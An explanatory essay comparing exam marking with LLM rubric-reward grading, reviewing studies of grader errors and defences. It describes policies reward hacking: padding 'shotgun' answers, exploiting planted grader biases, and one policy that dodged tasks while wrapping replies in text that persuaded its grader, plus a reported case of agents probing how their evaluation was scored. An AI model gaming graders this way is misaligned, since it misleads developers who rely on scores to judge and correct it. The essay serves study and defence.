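Exam boards keep checking examiners during marking, after the examiners have finished their training answers. Bramley (2008), in *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, describes how team leaders re-mark a sample of each examiner's scripts at one or more points. He collected these double-marked scripts from 38 papers set in 2006 by OCR and Cambridge's international board, in subjects from physics to English literature, and counted how often the examiner and the team leader gave a question exactly the same mark.

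When the mark scheme accepted only one answer, they agreed 99.4% of the time on one-mark questions and 97.0% on four-mark questions. When it listed several creditworthy points, the closest thing in an exam to a rubric, they agreed 96.7% of the time on one-mark questions and 89.7% on four-mark questions. That drop is roughly what we would expect if each mark were a separate decision with the same small chance of error, since 0.967⁴ is about 0.87.

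Marking agreement was lower when the mark scheme listed more creditworthy points than there were marks, by about four percentage points on one-mark and two-mark questions. Naming wrong answers, as a NOT line does, didn't clearly help. On questions with a single accepted answer, agreement was slightly lower where the scheme named a wrong answer. Bramley suggests the extra information may interfere with quickly matching answers to the scheme, though examiners may also write such lines mainly for questions that are hard to mark.

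These figures come from routine monitoring, so they may overstate how often two people marking independently would agree, but they still set a high standard for a grader. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed averaged 26 criteria per prompt. Their strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel of three leading models on 92.1% of verdicts, which leaves about two disputed verdicts per answer. If the errors were independent, all 26 verdicts would match for only 12% of answers. A marker who was right 96.7% of the time would get all 26 right for 42% of answers.

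Random errors of this size slow training down but don't push the policy in any particular direction, because they raise the scores of good and bad answers alike. A grader that tends to credit wrong items is a more serious problem.

### What grader errors do to a penalty

Suppose the policy could add an item that has probability p of being right. A right item earns w points. A wrong one should lose λ points (λ here is simply the size of the penalty), but the grader penalizes only a fraction d of wrong items and mistakenly credits a fraction f. Adding the item raises the expected score when

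p·w + (1 − p)(f·w − d·λ) > 0.

If an item has a 20% chance of being right and is worth 1 point if right and −1 if wrong, adding it changes the expected score by 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 under a perfect grader, which penalizes every error (d = 1) and credits none (f = 0). If the grader penalizes only 30% of errors and credits 10%, the change is 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.3) = +0.04. The rubric's penalty is the same in both cases, but with the second grader the policy gains by adding items that are wrong 80% of the time.

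The formula also gives the confidence above which an item is worth adding. Let n = d·λ − f·w, the average net points lost on a wrong item. Adding an item raises the expected score when p is above n/(w + n). If n is zero or negative, any item with some chance of being right raises the expected score. The table uses invented graders, with w = 1.

| Errors penalized (d) | Errors credited (f) | Break-even confidence when λ = 1 | Penalty needed for a 50% threshold |
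|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 5% | 43% | 1.3 |
| 30% | 10% | 17% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 11.0 |

Raising the penalty, which the last column suggests and which also works for a model that isn't averse to losing marks, can discourage correct statements here, because a grader that misses errors probably also penalizes some correct items. Suppose it wrongly penalizes 5% of correct items, while still giving them their point. With a penalty of 3.7, an item that is certain to be right is worth 1 − 0.05 × 3.7, or about 0.82 points. A 90% threshold with the grader in the third row would require a penalty of about 30. The same item would then be worth about −0.5, so the policy would score higher by leaving it out, even though it knew the item was true.

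A high penalty also has no effect on a type of error that the grader never catches, because d is zero for that type. The values of d and f are averages over the errors that the policy currently makes, and training can shift the policy toward errors that the grader misses.

### What a weak and a strong grader credited

Mahmoud and colleagues measured false credit but not missed penalties, because their rubrics had only positive weights. They first compared the verdicts of several possible training graders with the panel's majority verdict on the untrained model's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The table gives errors as a share of all verdicts.

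| Grader | False credit, medicine | Missed credit, medicine | False credit, science | Missed credit, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All four graders were more often too generous than too strict. The chance of false credit on an unmet criterion is higher than these figures, because many verdicts were on criteria the answer did meet. In medicine, the untrained model met about 29% of its criteria by weight. On that basis, GPT-4o-mini credited roughly one in seven unmet criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B roughly one in fifteen.

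The researchers then trained one policy with each of these two graders in each field. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, is a realistic choice because GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the training grader credited now but not at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria, weighted by points, that all three panel models reject. If an answer newly earns 5 points for advice on fluids and 3 for advice on clothing, and the whole panel rejects only the clothing criterion, the rate is 3/8, or 37.5%.

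| Training grader | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two in three newly credited points were for things the whole panel thought the answer had not done, up from about 39% at the start. The rise is better evidence of learning than the final level, because answers and verdicts both vary from one check to the next, so some new credits would probably appear without any learning. When the researchers trained policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

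The false credit coincided with worse answers on an outside measure, HealthBench graded by GPT-4.1. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

The panel's verdicts are not always correct, however. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field, using macro-F1, an accuracy score out of 100 that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, about level with the panel, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. An expert might therefore have allowed some of the strong grader's "false" credits.

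#### Three kinds of false credit

The four training runs produced 53,447 false credits, with about seven times as many from the weak grader as from the strong one. The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe the error in each case, grouped the descriptions into three types, and had a smaller model sort the cases by type. The examples in the table are invented and concern the baby with a fever.

| Type of false credit | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
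|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a requirement counts as the whole | 36.0% | Advises giving fluids and explains the signs of dehydration | "Keep her hydrated." |
| Something implied counts as stated | 34.6% | States that a fever under three months of age needs urgent care | "Young babies are more vulnerable to infection." |
| Something on the same topic counts as a match | 29.4% | Explains that the paracetamol dose depends on weight | "Paracetamol can help with a fever." |

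The most common specific error, at 32.9% of all cases, was crediting an answer that met only one of two required conditions. Graders made this error even though their instructions were to pass a criterion only if every part of it held, except for examples introduced by words such as "including".

All three errors favor shotgun answers. If the criteria require explanations, a perfect grader gives little credit to an answer that spends one sentence on each of ten topics. A grader that accepts passing mentions may give the same answer most of the points, so the policy gains even less reward by developing any of the topics.

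The mix of errors hardly changed during training or between graders. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that checking rubrics is fundamentally difficult, and not only for one model. They may be right, but both graders came from OpenAI, and the three error types are broad enough to cover most ways of wrongly passing a criterion that asks for content.

### Answers that contradict themselves

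OCR's contradiction rule takes more work to apply than the list rule. A marker can penalize oxygen in a list of halogens by checking that one item against the mark scheme, but to penalize a contradiction the marker has to compare items with each other, since either one might be acceptable alone.

A grader checking a short exam answer such as "arteriole, venule" for contradictions has only one pair to compare. The number of pairs grows much faster than the length of the answer, so 10 statements make 45 pairs and 28 make 378. Even a careful reader could miss the contradiction in a reply that tells a parent to go to hospital now and, a thousand words later, says that waiting until Monday is safe.

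Grading by criteria makes contradictions harder to catch. If a criterion is whether the answer advises going to hospital, the grader finds a sentence that does and marks the criterion as met. No criterion covers whether the answer contradicts that advice elsewhere. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the grader the whole rubric at once, but this doesn't solve the problem because the grader still gives a separate verdict on each criterion. Their measure of exploitation can't detect the problem either, because the panel graded the same criteria. If the panel also gave credit for the hospital sentence, the contradiction would not count as an error.

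Some rubrics contain a version of OCR's rule. One criterion in the medical set requires that an answer contain "no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions". But all the criteria that require the grader to verify correctness together carried only 3.6% of the weight, so an answer that contradicts itself would lose little credit.

A grader also has to tell contradictions from conditional advice. "Go to hospital now if she is under three months old, and otherwise watch her overnight" gives two different instructions that can both be right, and a doctor might want that reply for a parent who hasn't given the baby's age. "Some babies need to go to hospital, while others can wait" uses similar words but doesn't say which babies need to go. A strict rule against giving two recommendations would penalize the useful answer, while a lenient one would let the policy turn any contradiction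 into a vague conditional.

#### How many contradictions the grader must catch

For the candidate who is 60% sure of one answer and 40% sure of another, let c be the chance that the grader notices the contradiction and gives no credit. Writing only the likelier answer earns 0.6 on average and writing both earns 1 − c, so writing both scores higher unless the grader catches at least 40% of contradictions. With ten equally likely answers, writing one earns 0.1 on average and listing all ten earns 1 − c, so the grader has to catch at least 90% of contradictions to remove the advantage.

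*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* comes close to measuring c. Researchers at Huawei built 250 answers to questions about images. Each answer worked through the problem without choosing a final answer, though the correct one could appear several times. Their grader wrongly gave credit in 11.5% of its verdicts on these answers. If it treated hedged answers the same way, c would be 88.5%, which is more than enough for the 60/40 case but slightly less than the ten-way list requires.

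Graders probably do worse on medical advice than that figure suggests. The Huawei questions require a definite result, such as a number read off a chart, so an answer without one is visibly unfinished. Advice to a parent has no set place for a final answer, so it can look complete even if it never chooses between options. A test on medical replies would have to insert incompatible recommendations into otherwise good answers, at varying distances from each other, and count how many the grader caught.

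### Planting a bias in the grader

Real graders have many faults at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known fault. In their test environment, CHERRL, one grader applies the rubric as usual and a second checks only whether the answer contains a particular feature. The policy receives the rubric score, plus 0.5 if the feature is present.

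The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and on medical prompts from HealthBench, each time adding a reward bonus for one feature: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a certain layout. In six of the eight combinations of task and feature, the policy learned to earn the bonus, and the combined reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. This did not happen with blessings in the instruction-following tasks or layout in the medical ones, perhaps because the policy produced those features too rarely to learn from the bonus.

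The time before exploitation started varied widely. The researchers dated its start to the step at which the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, where a ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in answers that did the task well.

| Training task | Planted preference | Early odds ratio | Start of exploitation |
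|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| Instruction following | Layout | 0.86 | step 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | step 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |

Within each task, the policy found a feature sooner the more closely that feature was associated with good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature together with whatever made the answer good, so the feature spreads before the policy has learned that it earns reward by itself. The order stayed the same when they changed the size of the bonus. If this holds beyond six training runs, a policy trained with a medical rubric would find early that a grader gives too much credit for passing mentions, because good medical answers often cover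 many points.

A late start didn't mean less damage. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training raised the score to 47.4 without a planted bonus and to 44.4 with a bonus for particular words, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. Self-praise was also the worst of the three features for instruction following.

A planted bonus is simpler than any real bias, because the feature's presence always adds the same amount to the reward. The rubric grader may also have had faults of its own. But knowing when exploitation began let the researchers test ways of detecting it. A language model that compared answers from early and late in training found all six cases and dated five of them to within 16 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three. Exam boards that re-mark samples at several points have a similar advantage over those that check only at the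 start, provided someone compares the samples.

### Stronger graders

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B cut false credits to about a seventh, so a better grader helps. Developers can also improve the grader they have. The Huawei researchers trained theirs on the combined verdicts of several leading models, which raised its accuracy on individual criteria from 71.7% to 95.0%. The share of answers on which it judged every criterion correctly rose from 51.9% to 87.3%.

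But high agreement on a fixed set of answers doesn't guarantee that a grader will stay reliable in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this with GPT-OSS-120B as the ideal judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its 0-to-9 ratings of answers. Some of these graders rated answers immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained policies with each grader for up to 1,200 steps and had GPT-OSS-120B rate the policies' answers.

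With every grader that answered without reasoning first, the policy's ratings from that grader climbed toward the maximum while its ratings from GPT-OSS-120B eventually fell. Larger graders only delayed the fall, and giving the grader a rubric that GPT-OSS-120B had written for each prompt didn't prevent it. The 14-billion-parameter grader with rubrics had an agreement score of 89.7 with GPT-OSS-120B, where 100 is perfect. An 8-billion-parameter grader that reasoned first scored slightly lower, at 89.3, yet policies trained with it kept getting higher ratings from GPT-OSS-120B.

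When the researchers read the answers behind this apparent success for reasoning graders, they found that one policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to avoid the task and surround its reply with text that persuaded the grader it deserved a high rating. GPT-OSS-120B, the supposed ideal grader, also rated such replies highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training and preferred the policy's replies to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a public creative-writing benchmark. Policies based on two other models did not do as well on that benchmark.

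These graders gave one rating to the whole answer, so the study doesn't show what would happen with a reasoning grader and a list of criteria. But it weakens the case for a single overall score as a defense against padding, because policies can inflate that score in other ways. It also shows why a developer can't rely on a stronger model to certify the result. GPT-OSS-120B, which the policies fooled, was also the strong grader for Mahmoud and colleagues, whose runs were less than half as long. The small graders in Liu and colleagues had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and may have picked up its weak points. When graders were trained without that reasoning, the policies fooled those graders but not GPT-OSS-120B.

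### Panels

An exam board that doubts a mark can ask a second examiner, and a trainer can likewise ask several graders. The benefit depends on how the trainer combines their verdicts. The table assumes three graders that each penalize 30% of errors and credit 10%, and that err independently. The last column gives the average gain from adding the earlier item, which has a 20% chance of being right.

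| How the verdicts combine | Errors penalized | Errors credited | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 30% | 10% | +0.04 |
| Majority of three | 22% | 3% | +0.05 |
| Credit if all three agree, penalty if any one objects | 66% | 0.1% | −0.32 |

A majority vote weakens the penalty here, because an error that most graders miss goes unpenalized. Letting any single grader impose the penalty works much better, but it also increases false alarms. If each of three graders wrongly objects to 5% of correct statements, at least one of them will object to 14%.

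It is doubtful that the graders' errors are independent. If all three graders miss the same errors, the panel is no better than one grader and costs three times as much. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 share at least one weakness, since the same persuasive text worked on both. The panel members in Mahmoud and colleagues' study came from three companies, yet each matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts. Much of that agreement must reflect correct verdicts, but it leaves few cases where one member could catch what the others miss. The researchers used the panel only to evaluate answers, where three calls to leading models per answer are easier to afford than in training.

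### Code checks and hidden answers

The Huawei method, RLR3, takes some decisions away from the grader. Each criterion is labeled by whether a program can check it. If a program can, a language model only extracts the relevant value from the answer, such as a time, a number or a position in the image, and the program compares it with the correct value. A language model judges the other criteria. The designers prohibit rubrics that treat a judgment as an extracted value, such as one where the model reports "true" for "correctly describes the man in the red hat" and a program then confirms that "true" equals "true".

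The method also addresses the second type of false credit, in which a grader treats something implied as stated, by limiting what the models see. The model that extracts a value isn't shown the correct one, so it can't copy it from the reference or read it into an answer that only hints at it. Neither model sees the image, because a model that can work out the answer itself may credit a reply that never stated it.

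The researchers tested these choices by removing them in turn. Besides the answers with no final choice, they created answers that were wrong but plausible, irrelevant, or written to fool the grader, with 250 of each. The last three columns show how often the grader wrongly gave credit.

| Setup | Accuracy on ordinary answers | No final choice | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
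| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Judging model sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| No restriction on what the models see | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No code checks | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers is almost the same in every row, so a developer who tested only on those would see no reason to use the restrictions. The differences on the constructed answers are only a few points, but they matter because a policy can repeat any answer that wrongly earns credit.

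Hiding the correct value from the grading model should also make hedging less attractive. Suppose an answer gives both 3 and 4, and 4 is correct. A model that knows the correct value may find the 4 and report a match, but one that doesn't has to pick between them. If it picks at random, the candidate who is 60% sure of one value and 40% of the other earns 0.5 on average by writing both, compared with 0.6 for committing to the likelier one. If it always takes the first value, writing both with the likelier one first earns 0.6, the same as committing, as under OCR's first-n rule.

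Code checks compare values reliably, but they depend on a model to read those values from the answer, and that step is a weak spot. On answers written to fool the grader, criteria with code checks wrongly gave credit 21.4% of the time, compared with 13.7% for criteria that a model judged. Code checks did better on wrong but plausible answers, where they wrongly gave credit 3.2% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the other criteria.

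Programs could check about 61% of the criteria in the Huawei test set, which consists largely of questions with known answers. The share would be lower for a question such as a parent's about a fever. Once a model has extracted the number from the reply, a program can compare a dose with a permitted range, or an age limit with three months. The grader must still judge whether the advice to go to hospital is clear enough to act on.

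## What thousands of graded attempts do to a marking rule

A student sits an exam once, or perhaps a few times with different questions, and usually gets back only a total and a grade. If the marker credits a vague phrase by mistake, the student never finds out which one. A policy also gets only one score per answer, but it receives scores for a great many answers.

Grading the 153,600 answers in the 300-step run of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* would take roughly 4 million verdicts at about 26 criteria per prompt. This figure is illustrative, because the run settings and the rubric length come from two different papers. Mahmoud and colleagues' longer medical runs went through 12,519 prompts five times, with 16 answers per prompt on each pass, which makes about a million answers and 26 million verdicts. A grading error that affects one answer in 10,000 would probably never affect a particular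 student, but it would happen about 100 times in a run of a million answers, even if the policy never changed.

### How a rare error becomes a habit

The policy changes during training, however, and each grading error makes similar errors more likely. Suppose many medical rubrics have a criterion for naming the warning signs that call for urgent care. The policy occasionally writes "Watch for any warning signs" without naming one, and the grader wrongly credits this one time in ten.

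1. The policy writes eight answers to a question about a fever. One happens to contain the vague sentence, and the grader credits it.
2. If the answers are otherwise equally good, this one has an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven have −0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these figures the same whether the criterion carries 1% of the points or 20%.
3. The trainer makes all the words of that answer more likely, including the vague sentence.
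4. At the next step, the sentence appears in slightly more answers, some of them to other medical questions, so the grader has more chances to repeat its mistake.

When the grader is right, which is nine times in ten, the vague sentence earns nothing, so the answer ties with its group and has an advantage of zero. These attempts therefore do little to reverse the effect of the grader's mistakes.

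To see how this can build up, suppose the sentence starts in 1% of answers and each step raises its odds by 5%. The grader marks 512 answers per step.

| Step | Answers with the sentence | Wrong credits per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.5 |
| 50 | 10% | 5 |
| 100 | 57% | 29 |
| 150 | 94% | 48 |

The grader is no worse at step 150 than at the start, but it makes more than 90 times as many mistakes. In real training, the sentence spreads less smoothly. It spreads more slowly while it is rare, because most groups don't contain it and a policy that never writes it can't learn it. Once the sentence is common, the policy also writes variations on it. The ones the grader credits more often get higher scores, so the error rate can rise too.

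None of this requires the policy to see the rubric or to intend anything. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the policy received only the user's question. The trainer compares the answers and adjusts the policy, so a model with no information about the grading would change in the same way. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, did report in August 2026, though, that the OpenAI agents behind a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face seemed mainly to want to understand how their evaluation was scored.

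Wrong credits of this kind may not be rare. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient with a stent who asks how often to come in for checkups and whether that depends on the region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The model only said that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader gave it the credit.

To test how much such credits depend on what an answer contains, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the relevant criterion. On regrading, GPT-4o-mini still gave 82.0% of its original credits, and GPT-5.4-mini gave 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the graders kept 93.1% and 95.0%. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content behind, which would inflate the first two figures. Even so, a policy trained with GPT-4o-mini could apparently drop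 the substance of an answer and usually keep the credit. Fan and Yoon also found that removing a single unearned credit can turn an answer's advantage from positive to negative, so one wrong verdict can decide whether training encourages or discourages that answer.

### When a rising score stops meaning better answers

Researchers knew about this pattern before rubric rewards became common. In 2023, Gao and colleagues studied reward models, which learn to score answers from human preferences. As training pushed up the scores these models gave, answer quality rose, peaked and then fell. This is called reward over-optimization.

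Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same curve with rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, the model also answered prompts outside the training set, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. Claude costs at least 20 times as much, so they used it only for these checks.

On the medical test, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and in science every one ran to the length limit.

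Claude is an imperfect judge, but if it were always too strict by the same amount, that would lower the whole curve without bending it downward. Yang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that Claude's errors might change as the policy's answers change.

### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, offer an explanation for the peak and decline. They consider a trainer who maximizes the reward r minus a charge, β, for drifting away from the untrained model. The ideal policy then multiplies the untrained model's probability of each answer by

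exp(r/β),

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A smaller β means heavier optimization. With β at 0.1, an answer with a reward of 1 becomes about 148 times likelier relative to one with a reward of 0.5. The policy therefore ends up producing mostly answers from the top of the reward scale, and errors there matter far more than errors lower down.

To make this exact, they measure an answer's true quality by its rank among the untrained model's answers, from 0 to 1, and assume that the reward puts some of those ranks in the wrong order. If f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of an answer with reward u, the trained policy's average quality is

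∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) exp(u/β) du / [β(exp(1/β) − 1)].

This also equals its chance of beating a random answer from the untrained model. The next table applies the formula to three rewards. One ranks every answer correctly, one reverses the order of the worse half, and one reverses the order of the better half.

| Optimization | Correct ranking | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
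| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| β = 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Reversing the worse half does almost no harm, while reversing the better half produces a rise and fall like the one Yang and colleagues measured. Early on, a developer would have trouble telling the two faulty rewards apart.

Errors in marking the best scripts matter less in an exam than in AI training, because marking doesn't change what candidates write in the same sitting. If a marker mixes up the best two scripts out of 100, the other 98 candidates are unaffected.

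The model is too simple for shotgun answers because it assumes that the reward depends only on an answer's true quality. It can't represent a padded answer scoring higher than an equally good one without padding. But high-scoring answers get the extra probability whatever made them score highly, so the point about where errors matter should still apply.

#### Rubrics that separate strong answers

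Zhang and colleagues then tried to make rubrics more accurate for the best answers. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric for each prompt, then compared two strong answers from other models and added or changed criteria to tell them apart. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion for saying that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with these rubrics and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the model. On health prompts, the model trained with the first rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons. This rose to 26.5% when GPT-4.1 refined the rubrics using one pair of strong answers, and to 34.4% when it used four pairs from a varied set of models. Using a pair of weaker answers raised the figure only to 22.4%. In longer runs, models trained with the first rubrics peaked early and declined rapidly, while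 those trained with the refined rubrics didn't decline until late in training.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons. The researchers used one model for both roles to rule out differences in preferences, but this tends to inflate the win rates. The score on HealthBench, whose rubrics come from doctors, rose more modestly, from 0.300 to 0.351.

The refined rubrics were also still inaccurate on pairs of strong answers. With ties counted as errors, the best refined set agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 49.2% of the time, up from 40.3% for the first rubrics. The imaging criterion also rewards an answer for containing something more, so a rubric can become better at separating strong answers and still reward padding.

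### Secret mark schemes and fresh papers

Two precautions that protect exams don't protect a rubric reward in the same way. Exam boards keep a paper and its mark scheme secret until candidates have sat it, and they set new questions each time. Rubric training has close equivalents, since the policy never sees the rubric and most prompts have their own rubric.

Keeping rubrics secret does prevent the policy from learning what each one requires. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave untrained models the rubric as a list of instructions, the panel of leading models gave their answers an average reward of 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science. A policy trained with the weak grader never came close to those scores when it answered without the list. Training probably favors habits that raise scores under many rubrics, such as covering more topics and adding disclaimers. In that case, secrecy may even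 encourage shotgun answers, because including more items raises the chance of earning credit when the policy can't predict which ones will count.

New questions help only if the old tricks stop working on them. In training, the grader and the scoring formula stay the same from prompt to prompt, and so do many of the criteria. Yang and colleagues point out that generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur throughout the training set. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can earn that credit wherever the criterion appears, regardless of the content. Changing what earns credit as training goes on would be closer to setting a new exam.

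### Leaving out criteria at random

At each training step, Rubric Dropout leaves a new random share of each rubric's criteria out of the reward, always keeping at least three. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria so that their scores are comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric. The grader still checks every criterion in one call during training, so the method needs no extra computation.

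Suppose one answer is 4 points ahead of its group because of a single 4-point criterion, and another is 4 points ahead because of four 1-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both answers are ahead by 2 points on average. But the first is ahead by either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. In general, if an answer is ahead by δₖ on criterion k, which has weight wₖ, and each criterion drops out with probability f, the variance is

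f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ².

Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for answers that rely on one criterion, which should slow the policy's learning of such shortcuts. A shortcut's average reward relative to other answers stays the same. Yang and colleagues present this argument as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

The argument is not very encouraging about shotgun answers, because their lead typically comes from many small credits. Like the second answer, they therefore stay ahead whichever half of the rubric counts.

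The table shows average results for Qwen3-8B over steps 400 to 600, when the policy without dropout was already declining. "Overclaimed" is the share of test criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected.

| Criteria left out | Claude's score, medicine | Overclaimed, medicine | Claude's score, science | Overclaimed, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
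| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria lowered Claude's score to 27.7%, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. In science, with 50% left out, the largest gains were on demanding criteria. At step 600, answers met 55.9% of the criteria that required a comparison, up from 41.9%, while the share met for criteria that required examples rose by only about four points.

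The science results are fairly convincing, because both dropout rates also beat no dropout with models of 4 and 1.7 billion parameters. The medical results are weaker. Yang and colleagues ran most settings once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria left out. One run averaged 26.2%, clearly above the 23.2% without dropout, but the other averaged 23.1%.

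#### Near-duplicates

Dropout works less well when several criteria cover almost the same point. In a rubric about nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in small children, three of the 16 criteria concern how rare the injury becomes after about age five. If each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. Otherwise at least one remains, and a sentence making that point may still earn credit.

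Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and leaves out whole groups, so the three disappear together about half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across both subjects and all three model sizes. The largest gain came from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, but in the other pair of runs for that model, Block Dropout scored lower than ordinary dropout, 25.1% to 26.2%.

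### Adding criteria during training

Dropout only selects from existing criteria, so it can't penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. In an example from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that also discusses how the white solid dissolves in acid gets the same full score as one that stays on the question.

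Their method writes new criteria as the policy changes. For each prompt, it pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. A language model, o3-mini, lists the differences within each pair that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria. Its instructions tell it to separate helpful answers from those "gaming the system". The method then removes duplicates and adds about eight criteria to the original rubric. One of them requires that the answer avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", which directly penalizes shotgun answering without anyone having to foresee it.

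The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares the trained model's answers to general requests with those of a reference model. Because such judges tend to favor longer answers, AlpacaEval also reports a win rate adjusted for length.

| Training reward | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
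| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, with fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| The same, with new criteria from comparison with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| The same, with new criteria from comparison with the policy one step earlier | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Training on the human-written rubrics raised the win rate by 16.4 points, but the whole gain disappears after adjusting for length. Training on the new criteria beat the untrained model by only two or three points after the same adjustment, and a fixed set of general criteria, the same for every prompt, did almost as well. On the raw win rate, the new criteria look much better than the fixed ones, but some of that difference is probably due to longer answers.

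If criteria added during training come from the policy's answers, the rubric can drift toward whatever the policy already does. Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric guards against this by revising criteria only between training stages and keeping the original rubric's meaning fixed. A revision might replace "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location", which the earlier remark about regional guidelines would not meet. The method accepts a revision only if it brings the grader closer to reference judgments on held-out cases.

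MetaRubric also changes how a criterion earns credit. The grader separately scores whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. A second model then answers multiple-choice questions using only the policy's answer, which tests whether that answer contains the necessary facts. Compared with ordinary training on a fixed rubric, MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 points, depending on the model. Those gains come from all of MetaRubric's changes combined, so they don't show how much the revised criteria contributed.

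### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for loopholes in advance. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to attack each rubric and another to repair it.

1. The attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion while containing a serious defect. For a question about the capital of France, it might name Paris correctly but place it in Asia.
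2. The grader confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and serious.
3. The repairer revises the rubric so that the answer fails at least one criterion, and a reviewer checks that the other criteria still work.
4. The next attack targets the revised rubric. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

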